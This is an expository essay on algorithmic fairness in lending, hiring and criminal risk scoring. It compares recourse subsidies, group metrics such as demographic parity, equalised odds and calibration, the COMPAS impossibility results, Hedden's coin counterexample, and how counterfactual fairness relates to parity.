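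Their illustration uses the model X = (2 − A)U, where no useful classifier can equalise recourse perfectly. The government pays a subsidy to members of group 0 whose U is below some cut-off, and keeps the payment small enough that nobody moves from refusal to approval. The researchers compare the total paid out with the reduction in the gap between the groups' average recourse costs. The most expensive scheme they compare, which gives 1.5 to everyone in group 0 with U below −0.75, shrinks the gap most. It lowers the average gain that refused members of group 0 need for approval from about 1.6 to 0.9, close to the other group's 0.8.

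The scheme nearly equalises the group averages, but it leaves many individuals unequal to their twins and puts some people ahead of others who had been nearer to approval. Someone in group 0 with U = −0.8 starts at −1.6, receives 1.5 and ends up 0.1 short, while their twin in group 1 is 0.8 short. Someone in group 0 with U = −0.7 starts at −1.4, receives nothing and remains 1.4 short. A payment that tapered with income would be less arbitrary. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that in more complex cases the gap between twins could help to decide whom to support.

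*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* also concludes that changing the classifier may not be enough, but without using twins. Its method keeps a person's group fixed and looks for other circumstances that would explain a different decision. Effort is the distance between those circumstances and the person's actual ones, and opportunity is the range of circumstances that go with a favourable decision. In simulated hiring data where age-related circumstances affected one qualification, no model gave applicants equal opportunity, including one that predicted at random. This follows largely from the definition of opportunity, which includes the qualifications themselves, so predicting at random doesn't correct any imbalance in them. Equality then requires changing how people acquire qualifications, unless one decides that the imbalance is acceptable.

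### When lenders and other applicants respond

Subsidies can backfire if the decision-maker responds by raising its threshold. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study candidates who can pay to alter the features that a classifier sees. They prove that, because of this response, subsidising the disadvantaged group's costs can leave some candidates in both groups worse off and nobody better off, but they do not show that this is common. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) finds more promise in subsidies that lower the cost of recourse but not the cost of manipulation. Once these subsidies are large enough, raising them narrows the gap between groups in how often people take up recourse. These results therefore support paying for training more than they support lowering the cost of looking qualified.

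Lenders may also use recourse to serve their own interests. According to *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), a decision-maker that can set conditions may impose them on people it would otherwise accept outright. Even making recourse more productive can hurt applicants, because it can lead the decision-maker to demand more of them.

Where places are limited, applicants also compete with one another. In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) notes that if many people follow their recommendations, the score needed for acceptance rises, and some who did everything asked of them will fail again. A cost calculated for a fixed threshold is then too low. Jabbari proposes giving people higher or individually chosen targets, which makes success more likely but raises the cost.

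Bell and colleagues simulate what this does to groups over time. Each run lasts 20 rounds, with 1,000 people competing for 100 places in the first round and 100 newcomers joining in each later round. The selection comes close to demographic parity, but the weaker members of the disadvantaged group start with lower scores than their counterparts in the other group. When the gap in starting scores was largest and both groups tried equally hard, successful members of the disadvantaged group had put in 1.64 times as much effort as those in the other group and waited about 1.6 rounds longer. When the disadvantaged group tried twice as hard on average, its successful members got in at about the same time as those in the other group, but had put in 1.6 times as much effort.

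The researchers consider this unfair on a luck-egalitarian view of equality of opportunity, which holds that people should not lose out through circumstances they did not choose. Following the economist John Roemer, they argue that people should be compared only with others in similar circumstances. They propose dividing the places between the groups in proportion to size and picking the highest scorers from each. In simulations with equal effort and the largest starting gap, this removed almost all the difference in waiting time and cut the ratio of efforts from 1.64 to 1.21. When the disadvantaged group tried harder, however, the ratio rose slightly, from 1.61 to 1.67. The remedy also selects some people over others with higher scores, and the simulations do not measure the resulting loss to the institution.

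### An influence or a burden

Equal cost for twins is a criterion of substantive fairness, although, like counterfactual fairness, it forbids the attribute to influence an outcome, in this case a cost instead of a decision. Procedural fairness concerns the grounds for a decision, and with X = (2 − A)U there may be nothing wrong with the grounds. The lender can apply one threshold to everybody, and the threshold can predict repayment perfectly. A refused member of group 0 can still object to having to do twice as much as their twin to pass it, which is an objection to a burden. The two criteria that compare averages belong more clearly with substantive fairness, since a difference can violate them even if the attribute did not cause it.

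This requirement is a limited kind of substantive fairness. A classifier that required a 92-hour week from everyone would satisfy all three criteria if everyone started from the same hours, and so would one that left all refused applicants equally far from an approval they could never reach. The criteria also do not limit how many people in each group the lender refuses. Green objects that most fairness criteria consider only a single decision point. These three go further because they take account of what a refused person has to do next, but they do not reduce the harm of being refused in the meantime, which is the other thing he asks for.

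## Judging fairness by the outcomes of groups

A lender can use acceptable grounds, make the same decision for every applicant and their twin, and make refusals equally easy to reverse, yet still lend far more to one group than to the other. This could happen if most members of one group came from a region where everyone earned less. Someone who objects to this difference in lending is judging fairness by the outcomes of groups.

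### The case for looking at results

If merit is unjustly distributed, a procedure that identifies it correctly will pass on the injustice, and greater accuracy makes the problem worse. The legal scholar Ben Eidelson makes this point in an abstract for Aarhus University's *Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Rule 1, for example, makes no mistakes but leaves a 25-point gap in approval rates. Drawing lots for the same five loans would give every applicant a 62.5 per cent chance.

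Testing the evidence more strictly does not remove the difficulty. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes testing whether a piece of evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustice. A predictive policing algorithm fails this test, while a camera-based system passes. On the paper's account, punishing people on evidence that fails is more problematic. In the loan example, group membership fails because the two groups would repay equally often if employers paid them equally. Income passes because it would still separate those who repay from those who default. Rule 1 therefore relies only on evidence that passes, but Q1 still goes without a loan because of the employers' discrimination.

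A group that gets fewer loans will find it harder to buy homes and start businesses, even if every refusal was well founded. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of bias leave out these effects because they reflect the decision-maker's interests and treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. If the lender gains from every repaid loan and loses on every default, Rule 1 is the most profitable rule, so it is unbiased under such a definition. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between groups and within them.

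A gap between groups may be the only sign of a wrong that outsiders can see. A refused applicant knows only about their own refusal, and the formula is often a trade secret. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that anyone can check a group metric from the predictions and actual outcomes, without examining how the algorithm works. ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that does not ask for a defendant's race.

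### What each metric measures

Applied to the loan example, the main metrics give opposite verdicts on the two rules.

| | Rule 1: advantaged | Rule 1: disadvantaged | Rule 2: advantaged | Rule 2: disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 75% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |

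Rule 1 satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity but violates demographic parity. Rule 2 satisfies demographic parity but violates the other two, entirely because of Q1. Q1 is one of the two people in the disadvantaged group who would default, and one of the three whom Rule 2 approves.

Not all group metrics measure substantive fairness. Equalised odds and predictive parity concern how well a procedure predicts, and a perfect predictor satisfies both no matter how unequally it distributes loans. The same is true of calibration, which requires that people with the same score turn out positive equally often in each group. Demographic parity, by contrast, concerns who receives the benefit. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers it well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

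Equalised odds is harder to categorise than this suggests, because errors are also burdens, and it matters who bears them. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari offer a principle that explains why different metrics seem right in different cases. Under this principle, people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, regardless of morally arbitrary traits. If the ability to repay justifies receiving a loan, the lender should compare people in each group who would repay, as equalised odds does. If the decision itself justifies a later benefit or harm, the comparison should be between people in each group who received the same decision, as in predictive parity. The principle does not determine what justifies an inequality, so Q1 and the lender could both accept it and still disagree about Rule 1.

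### Why the two sides in the COMPAS dispute could both be right

Besides the gap in false positives, ProPublica found that COMPAS more often labelled white defendants who reoffended as low risk. Northpointe, the program's maker, replied that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity, and the criminologist Anthony Flores and two colleagues added that it is well calibrated. Chouldechova shows that these findings are connected.

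Her derivation needs only arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, known as the base rate, and let PPV be the share of high-risk labels that are correct. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people, the program correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) reoffenders as high risk. For each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Dividing the number of incorrect labels by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

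FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates, their false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both be equal unless the program makes no errors. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white ones reoffended, so the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders was about 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white ones. With equal PPV and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would therefore have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. ProPublica counted scores above 4 out of 10 as high risk. Some critics preferred a cut-off of 7, but error rates also differ widely at that cut-off.

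The formula also applies to Rule 2, if "positive" now means approval and p is the share who would repay. In the disadvantaged group, p is one half, so the first factor is 1. The PPV is two thirds, so the second factor is one half. The FNR is zero, so multiplying the factors gives the 50 per cent in the table.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They require calibration within groups, so that of the people scored 0.7, for example, 70 per cent in each group reoffend. They also require that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who don't reoffend. Call these averages y and x. Calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal to its base rate, so

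py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p).

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is when y is 1 and x is 0, which means the scores predict perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

Rule 1 falls under the theorem's exception for perfect prediction, which shows that the theorem has little to do with the distribution of benefits. A perfect version of COMPAS would have satisfied both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's while labelling 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants high risk.

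The base rates may not measure reoffending accurately. COMPAS's critics and defenders counted someone as a reoffender if the police arrested them again, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that arrests reflect policing as well as crime. If officers watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, part of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent comes from a difference in detection. The conflict between the fairness criteria also depends on how strict they are. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, define a weaker criterion related to calibration that is compatible with equalised odds in non-trivial cases.

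Some researchers concluded from these results that fair prediction is impossible. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reply that treating a conflict between statistics as if it made fairness impossible is "mistaking the map for the territory". Whether they are right depends on how a metric relates to fairness. If fairness consists in equal rates, an imperfect predictor must be unfair wherever base rates differ. If unequal rates are only evidence of unfairness, the theorems show that this evidence is sometimes misleading. If equal rates are a means to a more equal society, the theorems do not settle which gaps are most useful to close.

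### Parity as what fairness consists in

If fairness is defined as parity, a change can make a decision rule fairer while helping nobody. The lender could make Rule 1 satisfy demographic parity by also refusing P1, who would repay. Each group would then have a 50 per cent approval rate, but P1 would be worse off and no applicant would be better off. In another abstract for the workshop that Aarhus University documents, the philosopher Sune Holm raises this "levelling down" objection against equality of opportunity, which requires the lender to approve an equal share of qualified people in each group.

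Hedden has a more general argument. He lists eleven statistical criteria and looks for a predictor that is plainly fair but violates them, since one such case is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. In his example, each person is randomly given a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads, and randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as their risk score, and predicts heads if that number is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other algorithm could be expected to do better.

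Suppose room A contains twelve coins labelled 0.75 and eight labelled 0.125, while room B contains ten labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4. If the share of heads among coins with each label equals that label, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
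| Heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| Predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

The algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria, including demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity, and satisfies only calibration within groups. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50/50, but it treats nobody in that room unfairly. Hedden concludes that none of the criteria, except perhaps calibration within groups, is necessary for a fair prediction.

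He acknowledges that the example is unrealistic, because race influences what people have and how they behave, while room membership doesn't influence anyone's coin. To answer the worry that the coins were handed out fairly, he describes a second version in which people acquired their features through injustice and only then went to rooms at random. In this version, the algorithm still isn't unfair to anyone on the basis of their room.

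This answers part of the worry. In both versions, the room a person is in doesn't explain their features, because people enter the room after the injustice has occurred. But in the loan example, group membership explains why Q1 earns 40 instead of 50. Hedden says that unfairness "in virtue of" a trait is best understood as treatment that the trait causes or explains, and he notes that this can include cases where the trait acts indirectly. On that reading, Rule 1 might be unfair to Q1 in virtue of group membership, even though the coin algorithm is unfair to nobody.

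### Why social groups are not like rooms

The philosopher David Gray Grant points to another difference between coins and people. Each coin is labelled with its exact chance of heads, so nobody is a better prospect than their evidence suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grant argues that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, such as an address in a prosperous area, so those who would repay a loan have trouble showing that they would. He calls this "evidentiary unfairness". If the lender saw only neighbourhoods, it might refuse Q3, who earns 60, along with Q0, who earns 30.

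Grant still thinks fairness requires a form of equalised odds, but he classifies people by what they were like at the time of the decision, not by what happened afterwards. Someone with a coin labelled 0.75 was likely to get heads even if it landed tails, so predicting heads was not an error. On this version, the coin algorithm makes no errors in either room and Hedden's counterexample fails. But an auditor can no longer check this criterion from a table of predictions and results, because nobody can observe a defendant's true risk at the time of sentencing.

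In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Lazar and Stone accept that the coin algorithm is fair but deny that this shows much about real algorithms. In the coin case, the differences between the rooms have an innocent statistical explanation, nothing is at stake, and neither room has a history of oppression. They suggest that the arrangement would begin to look less fair if people in room B had to play repeatedly for money, and even less fair if those people were already victims of injustice. A norm can apply in a particular society without applying in every imaginable one. In *Proceed with Caution* (2022), Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach likewise hold that background injustice affects which cases count as alike.

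Lazar and Stone propose that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. Exam-monitoring software that fails on darker skin because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm would violate this requirement. Because the requirement concerns avoidable failure, it doesn't demand equal error rates where a gap is an innocent artefact. Rule 1 also satisfies it, since it already predicts perfectly for both groups. Lazar and Stone distinguish justice in predictions from justice in outcomes, which they consider more important.

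The philosopher Lily Hu uses the contrast with real people to criticize calibration, the one criterion that Hedden did not reject. Defenders of calibration say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for members of different groups. Hu (2025), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that a real person belongs to many groups at once. In her example, an algorithm is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, and gives a score of 8 to Emily, a white woman aged 20. Of the people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80 per cent of those who are white, 80 per cent of those aged 20, 67.5 per cent of women, and 70 per cent of white women aged 20. What Emily's score means therefore depends on which group she is compared with. Statisticians call the question of which group to use the reference class problem, and calibration assumes an answer to it.

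The problem cannot arise for people who have only a room and a coin. This is not a defence of equalised odds or demographic parity, since Hu argues that no group statistic can guarantee fair treatment of an individual. She leaves open whether calibration matters to fairness in some other way. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* also denies that calibration is necessary, arguing that we don't regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as proof of unfair bias.

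Hedden's argument therefore refutes the claim that equal error rates or equal approval rates are part of what fairness means in every case. His critics have shown that it does not rule out fairness requirements that depend on a group's actual history.

### Parity as evidence

A gap between groups can be a reason to investigate even if it is not itself unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a view of this kind to Deborah Hellman, who focuses on the ratio of false positives to false negatives. A court that sets a threshold for "high risk" is deciding how many harmless people it will detain to avoid releasing one dangerous person. On this view, fairness requires the court to weigh those errors in the same way for Black and white defendants, and a difference in the ratio between the two groups suggests that it has not.

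The ratio of false positives to false negatives can also differ between groups only because they reoffend at different rates. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, a test wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who would not reoffend and misses 20 per cent of those who would. If 50 people in the first group would reoffend, the test produces 5 false positives and 10 false negatives. If 20 people in the second group would, it produces 8 false positives and 4 false negatives. The ratio is 1 to 2 in the first group and 2 to 1 in the second, although the test's error rates are the same in both.

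Hedden can accept this use of metrics, and says that violations of the criteria he rejects may still be some evidence of unfairness. The strength of this evidence depends on what else could have produced the gap. The 25-point gap under Rule 1 would rightly make an auditor suspicious. The auditor would then find from repayment records that the lender had made no errors, and would use the applicants' payslips to trace the gap to their employers. A disparity can thus reveal an injustice that the decision-maker did not commit, and that the auditor would have missed by inspecting only the lender's rule.

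### Parity as a means to a more equal society

Others value parity for its effects. This view follows from Green's substantive equality, which concerns whether a practice sustains or weakens social hierarchies. More loans for the disadvantaged group might narrow differences in wealth and standing, and that would be a reason to adopt Rule 2 whether or not Rule 1 wronged anyone. Parity in decisions is only one means to this end, and Green also wants reforms before and after the decision.

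Advocates of this approach disagree about who has the complaint. Hellman argues that a decision-maker has a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice, as the lender does when it refuses Q1 for earning a wage that discrimination has lowered. In workshop abstracts published by Aarhus University, Eidelson doubts this and puts more weight on the future effects of such decisions, which can entrench patterns that undermine equality of status and opportunity. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen is also sceptical of a duty not to compound injustice. He contrasts it with a duty not to worsen the position of people who are already unjustly badly off, which would cover mostly the same cases. The two duties differ when a refusal would harm someone whose disadvantage is unjust but unrelated to the reason for refusing them.

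If parity is a means to an end, the right metric depends on how decisions affect people. A false "high risk" label harms a defendant if it leads to jail but may help if it leads to a support programme, so the same gap in false positives could require opposite responses. Approval can also do harm. Under Rule 2, Q1 receives a loan and defaults. If default brings debt collectors and a ruined credit record, equal approval rates may leave the disadvantaged group worse off.

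Hedden thinks a society with several aims should not expect the predictor to achieve all of them. He compares this with a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. Rather than exempt them, a city would do better to keep the charge and cut their taxes, which would reduce both traffic and inequality. Similarly, a lender could predict correctly that Q1 will default and lend anyway, or a government could guarantee the loan or make employers pay equal wages. Hedden concedes that such measures may be politically impossible, in which case changing the algorithm may be the best remaining option. Lazar and Stone are wary of this because engineers who adjust predictions to build the society they favour may bypass the democratic process.

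## Why causal criteria are mistaken for group fairness

A lender that calls its decisions "independent of" group membership might mean that it approves the same share of each group, which is statistical independence. It might instead mean that no applicant would get a different decision in the other group, so that membership has no causal influence on any individual's decision. In the loan example, Rule 2 is independent in both senses and Rule 1 in neither, so someone who knew only these two rules could easily think the two senses are equivalent.

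### The argument that the two are equivalent

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that the two criteria are nearly equivalent. They assume that background factors are independent of the protected attribute, as in the loan example, where the four values of U are equally likely in both groups. They also defend this assumption on moral grounds. They take background factors to represent what is fair to hold for or against a person, and they think it would be wrong for that to vary with race or sex.

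One of their two theorems states that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. If D₀ and D₁ are the decisions a person would get in group 0 and group 1, the proof amounts to

P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D₀ = 1) = P(D₁ = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 1).

The outer steps hold because background factors have the same distribution in both groups, so each group is representative of everyone. The middle step holds because a counterfactually fair rule gives twins the same decision. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) had shown much the same result a few months earlier.

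The other theorem goes in the opposite direction, stating that any predictor satisfying demographic parity can be "trivially modified" to satisfy counterfactual fairness. The modification is to declare that the predictor's own output is the background factor. The output has the same distribution in both groups, so it meets the independence assumption, and a new predictor that repeats this output will not change when A changes.

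The lender that approved P2, P3, Q0 and Q1 accepted half of each group, but under the income equation, every applicant's twin gets the opposite decision. The theorem lets us replace U with a new background factor that is 1 for the four people approved and 0 for the four refused. Q0's twin is now someone like P2 or P3, whom the lender also approves. The lender's decisions are the same as before, and only the definition of who is whose twin has changed.

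Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that the causal model in the proof is trivial, and they cite earlier work by Nilforoshan and colleagues showing that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is specified. But if we may choose the model after seeing the decisions, the theorem shows only that the rule is counterfactually fair under some imagined causal account of the applicants. That does not support their conclusion that the two criteria are "basically equivalent when considered across an entire population". *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) nevertheless cites the theorems as proof of equivalence and rejects counterfactual fairness partly for that reason.

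Rosenblatt and Witter also reran the law-school experiment. Their simplest benchmark measures how far each student's predicted grade is from the average for their race and sex, in standard deviations, and converts the result to the scale of the whole population. It satisfied parity with an error of 0.919, compared with 0.936 for the predictor based on estimated knowledge. However, the methods ranked a group of 40 Black men very differently. Rosenblatt and Witter were surprised that algorithms could be fair under the same definitions and disagree so much about individuals. The disagreement is less surprising if the definitions are not equivalent. Parity constrains only the overall distribution of predictions, and each method is counterfactually fair only relative to its own causal model.

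### What data cannot reveal about a twin

Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity when background factors are independent of the attribute, but rejects the converse. Silva's counterexample uses nearly the same calculation as the benchmark. Let X₀ and X₁ be the scores that one person would have in each group. Suppose that both follow bell curves, with averages μ₀ and μ₁, standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, and a correlation of ρ. The predictor is

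Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A,

which says how far someone is above or below their own group's average. It has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies parity. But it is counterfactually fair only if everyone would be equally far from the average in either group, which requires ρ = 1. If ρ is 0.5, the twins of people who are 2 standard deviations above average are only 1 above on average, and most of them lie somewhere between −0.7 and 2.7. No dataset can reveal ρ, because each person has only one of the two scores.

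Silva thinks the mistaken theorem treats a mathematical construction as a real cause. We can always describe someone's income by their group and their percentile within that group, and percentiles have the same distribution in every group by definition. It doesn't follow that a woman at the 60th percentile for women would have been at the 60th percentile for men had she been a man.

In the loan example, counterfactual fairness does follow from parity, because the income equation gives twins the same rank in their respective groups. A lender that approves the same share of each group, starting with the highest earners, will therefore treat twins alike. Silva discusses a similar case and notes that parity leads to counterfactual fairness there only under a strong causal assumption. Someone who forgets this assumption may think that parity alone is enough.

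Silva also accepts some blame for the confusion. The 2017 paper that introduced counterfactual fairness has an appendix called "Relation to Demographic Parity", which mostly discusses a less standard version of parity that requires predictions to be functionally rather than statistically independent of the attribute. Silva says the appendix should have distinguished this version more clearly from the usual comparison of rates.

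### Equal rates, but the opposite decision for every twin

The lender that approved P2, P3, Q0 and Q1 used a perverse rule, but parity can also fail to protect individuals under an ordinary rule. Suppose half of all men and half of all women are assertive, and let U = 1 for assertive people and 0 for everyone else. Former employers write good references only for assertive men and unassertive women. Let X = 1 for people with a good reference and 0 for everyone else, so that X = U for men and X = 1 − U for women. A recruiter who does not know anyone's sex hires every applicant with a good reference.

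| | Assertive (U = 1) | Not assertive (U = 0) | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | hired | rejected | 50% |
| Women | rejected | hired | 50% |

The recruiter is blind to sex and satisfies demographic parity, yet every applicant would have got the opposite decision if they had been the other sex. The equations come from von Kügelgen and colleagues, who use them to make a similar point about recourse. An auditor who compared only hiring rates would miss the problem, but would notice it immediately if they knew which applicants were assertive.

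### The same decision for every twin, but unequal rates

The converse can also fail if background factors are not independent of the attribute among the people a lender deals with. Suppose that in the loan example everyone in the advantaged group applies, but only those in the disadvantaged group with a U of 2 or 3 do, perhaps because the rest expect to be refused. The applicants are then P0, P1, P2, P3, Q2 and Q3. Rule 2 still gives each applicant the same decision as their twin, but it approves both disadvantaged applicants and three of the four others, so the approval rates are 100 and 75 per cent.

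Group membership does not affect U here, but it affects who applies, so group membership and U are associated among applicants. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* proves more generally that all counterfactually fair predictors satisfy parity only if selection leaves the attribute independent of what people's features would have been in each group. A confounder can also make a counterfactually fair predictor violate parity. This may have happened with COMPAS, since its scores are counterfactually fair by race under Rho and colleagues' causal diagram despite the gap between groups.

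Enforcing parity on such applicants could wrong someone. If a researcher knew only the six applicants' incomes and assumed that U had the same distribution in both groups, a natural model would match people by income rank. Q2, who earns 50, is the lower earner of the two disadvantaged applicants, so the model would match Q2 with the lower half of the advantaged group, P0 and P1. If the lender kept refusing P0 and approving P1, the model would imply that Q2 should get a loan only half the time. But Q2's twin earns 60 under the true equation and is certain to get a loan.

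*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* illustrates the danger with a disabled applicant to law school who can study for only half as many hours as others. Anyone who gets that far is probably exceptional, but a model of this kind would treat the applicant as average. Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor can recognise the achievement, for example by combining the applicant's actual grade with the grade they would have earned without the disability. If the disability never raises anyone's grades, this predictor will rate a disabled applicant at least as highly as a non-disabled applicant with the same grades. Both sides seem right, because the objection applies to a model fitted to applicants without accounting for how they came to apply, while Silva's reply assumes a model that gets the counterfactual grades right.

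Path-specific versions of the criterion are even further from parity. If the path through income is permissible, Rule 1 counts as fair in the original example, even though its approval rates differ between groups.

### When causal fairness matches a group metric

Parity may also be the wrong group metric to compare with counterfactual fairness. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) shows that the matching metric depends on why the attribute is associated with the recorded outcome.

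Their theorem concerns X*, the part of a person's file that the attribute A does not influence. A counterfactually fair predictor depends only on X*, so its group fairness depends on how X* is related to A in the data. In a causal diagram, two variables may be associated if a path of arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point. A path carries no association if two of its arrows point into the same variable, unless we look only at people with a particular value of that variable. For instance, if A and X* both affect who applies for a loan, they may be unrelated in the population but associated among applicants. Holding fixed a variable on the path that does not have two of the path's arrows pointing into it stops the path from carrying an association.

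Anthis and Veitch apply these rules to three common situations.

| How the bias arises | Example | Matching metric |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute affects how the outcome is recorded | Police record one racial group's crimes more often | Demographic parity |
| The attribute and the outcome affect who is in the data | Illness and wealth both affect who has a lab test | Equalised odds |
| The attribute and the predictors affect who is in the data | Group and finances both affect who uses a particular bank | Calibration |

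In the police example, suppose 40 in every 100 people in each group commit a crime. The police record all 40 in the first group but only 20 in the second. A program that identified the offenders perfectly would flag 40 per cent of each group, so it would satisfy parity. But an auditor who relied on police records would think it had wrongly flagged 20 of the 80 people in the second group with no recorded crime, and would report a false positive rate of 0 per cent for the first group and 25 per cent for the second.

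For the lab tests, suppose there are 100 richer and 100 poorer people, with 20 ill in each group. All the richer people get tested, but the only poorer people who do are the 20 who are ill and 20 of the 80 who are healthy. A program that flags 80 per cent of ill people and 10 per cent of healthy people, whatever their wealth, will flag 24 per cent of the richer people tested and 45 per cent of the poorer ones. It violates parity because the poorer people tested are more often ill, but it satisfies equalised odds.

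Anthis and Veitch tested the theorem by adding an artificial protected attribute to the Adult census data and introducing each bias in turn. Their counterfactually fair predictor had a gap of at most 0.004 on the metric that the theorem matched to that bias, and gaps of between 0.08 and 0.82 on the other two. When the attribute and the outcome affected who was in the data, an ordinary predictor was more accurate on the biased data (87.7 per cent against 86.1), but the fair predictor was more accurate on unbiased data (86.6 per cent against 85.7).

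The theorem depends on restrictive assumptions. It requires the link between attribute and outcome to be "purely spurious", so that once we know someone's group, only X* helps to predict the outcome. This excludes the loan example, where group membership lowers income and income determines repayment. It probably also excludes many real disputes about lending and hiring. The theorem also assumes that no causal effects cancel exactly, which excludes the recruiter example, where the rule satisfies parity only because the effect of sex helps as many people as it harms.

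The assumption that effects do not cancel exactly is usually reasonable for a process nobody designed, but less so for a classifier trained to equalise approval rates, because that training rewards cancellation. Anthis and Veitch suggest using group metrics both to detect violations of counterfactual fairness and to enforce it, but their theorem supports detection better than enforcement.

The match with calibration needs a further condition. Suppose applicants repay exactly when their U is at least 2, and the lender approves everyone with a U of at least 1. The lender's decisions are counterfactually fair, because they depend only on U, which group membership does not affect. But if the applicants are again P0, P1, P2, P3, Q2 and Q3, only two of the three approved applicants from the advantaged group repay, compared with both of those from the disadvantaged group. Calibration follows if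 a score keeps all the information that X* contains about the outcome, but it can fail once the lender turns the score into a yes or no. The coins in Hedden's two rooms illustrate the same problem.

### Equal average recourse and equal recourse for twins

The same confusion arises over the effort needed to reverse a refusal. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (2023) makes the same distinction between group averages and the effort required of individuals. Most research concerns groups, and *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes a "heavy focus" on differences in effort across demographics. Averages may appeal partly because they can be compared. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* points out that any individual measure of effort raises the question of what baseline would be fair for that person.

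Twins can face different requirements even when the average requirement is the same for men and women. Everyone the recruiter rejects needs one good reference, so the averages are equal, but each rejected applicant's twin was hired and needs nothing.

Equal costs for twins do guarantee equal averages, as long as background factors are independent of the attribute. If twins always face the same cost r, then r depends only on background factors and we can write it as g(U). The people refused are those for whom g(U) is above zero, so the average cost for refused people in group a is

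E[g(U) | g(U) > 0, A = a].

If U has the same distribution in both groups, this average and the share of people refused are the same in both, so the rule also satisfies demographic parity.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues nevertheless write that "empirically, the converse does not hold either". In their simplest simulation, background factors were independent of the attribute, and classifiers that used those factors gave twins exactly equal costs. But the groups' average costs still differed, by 0.58 for a support vector machine and 0.90 for logistic regression.

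Errors in the causal model that the researchers learned from data don't explain the gaps, because the gaps are identical when the costs are calculated with the true model. Chance alone is also an unlikely explanation, even though the researchers compared only 50 refused people from each group. In this simulation, refused people's costs should have a standard deviation of about 1, so the difference between two averages of 50 has a standard error of about 0.2. The gaps are roughly three and four times that standard error.

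The cause may be how the researchers prepared the data. They roughly balanced their 500 observations by group and by outcome. If they balanced the outcomes within each group, they in effect selected people by outcome, so background factors were no longer independent of the attribute. That would itself create a gap. Whatever the cause, the results do not contradict the derivation, which concerns a whole population rather than a small sample from it.

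### Auditing without twins

Auditors have a practical reason to rely on averages. They cannot observe how the same person would have been classified with a different protected attribute, so comparing rates between groups is often the only test they can run.

In that test, a gap in approval rates proves that the rule is not counterfactually fair only if background factors are independent of the attribute, because a counterfactually fair rule would then produce equal rates. If they are not independent, an auditor might condemn Rule 2 merely because few disadvantaged people had applied. Equal rates do not prove that a rule is counterfactually fair, as the recruiter example shows.

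Bhadane and colleagues apply this reasoning to admissions at Berkeley. They show that if no hidden factor influenced both sex and the other variables, a test for parity is also a valid test for counterfactual fairness. Berkeley's overall admission rates would fail this test, but the reason could be that sex influenced applicants' choice of department, which in turn affected their chance of admission.

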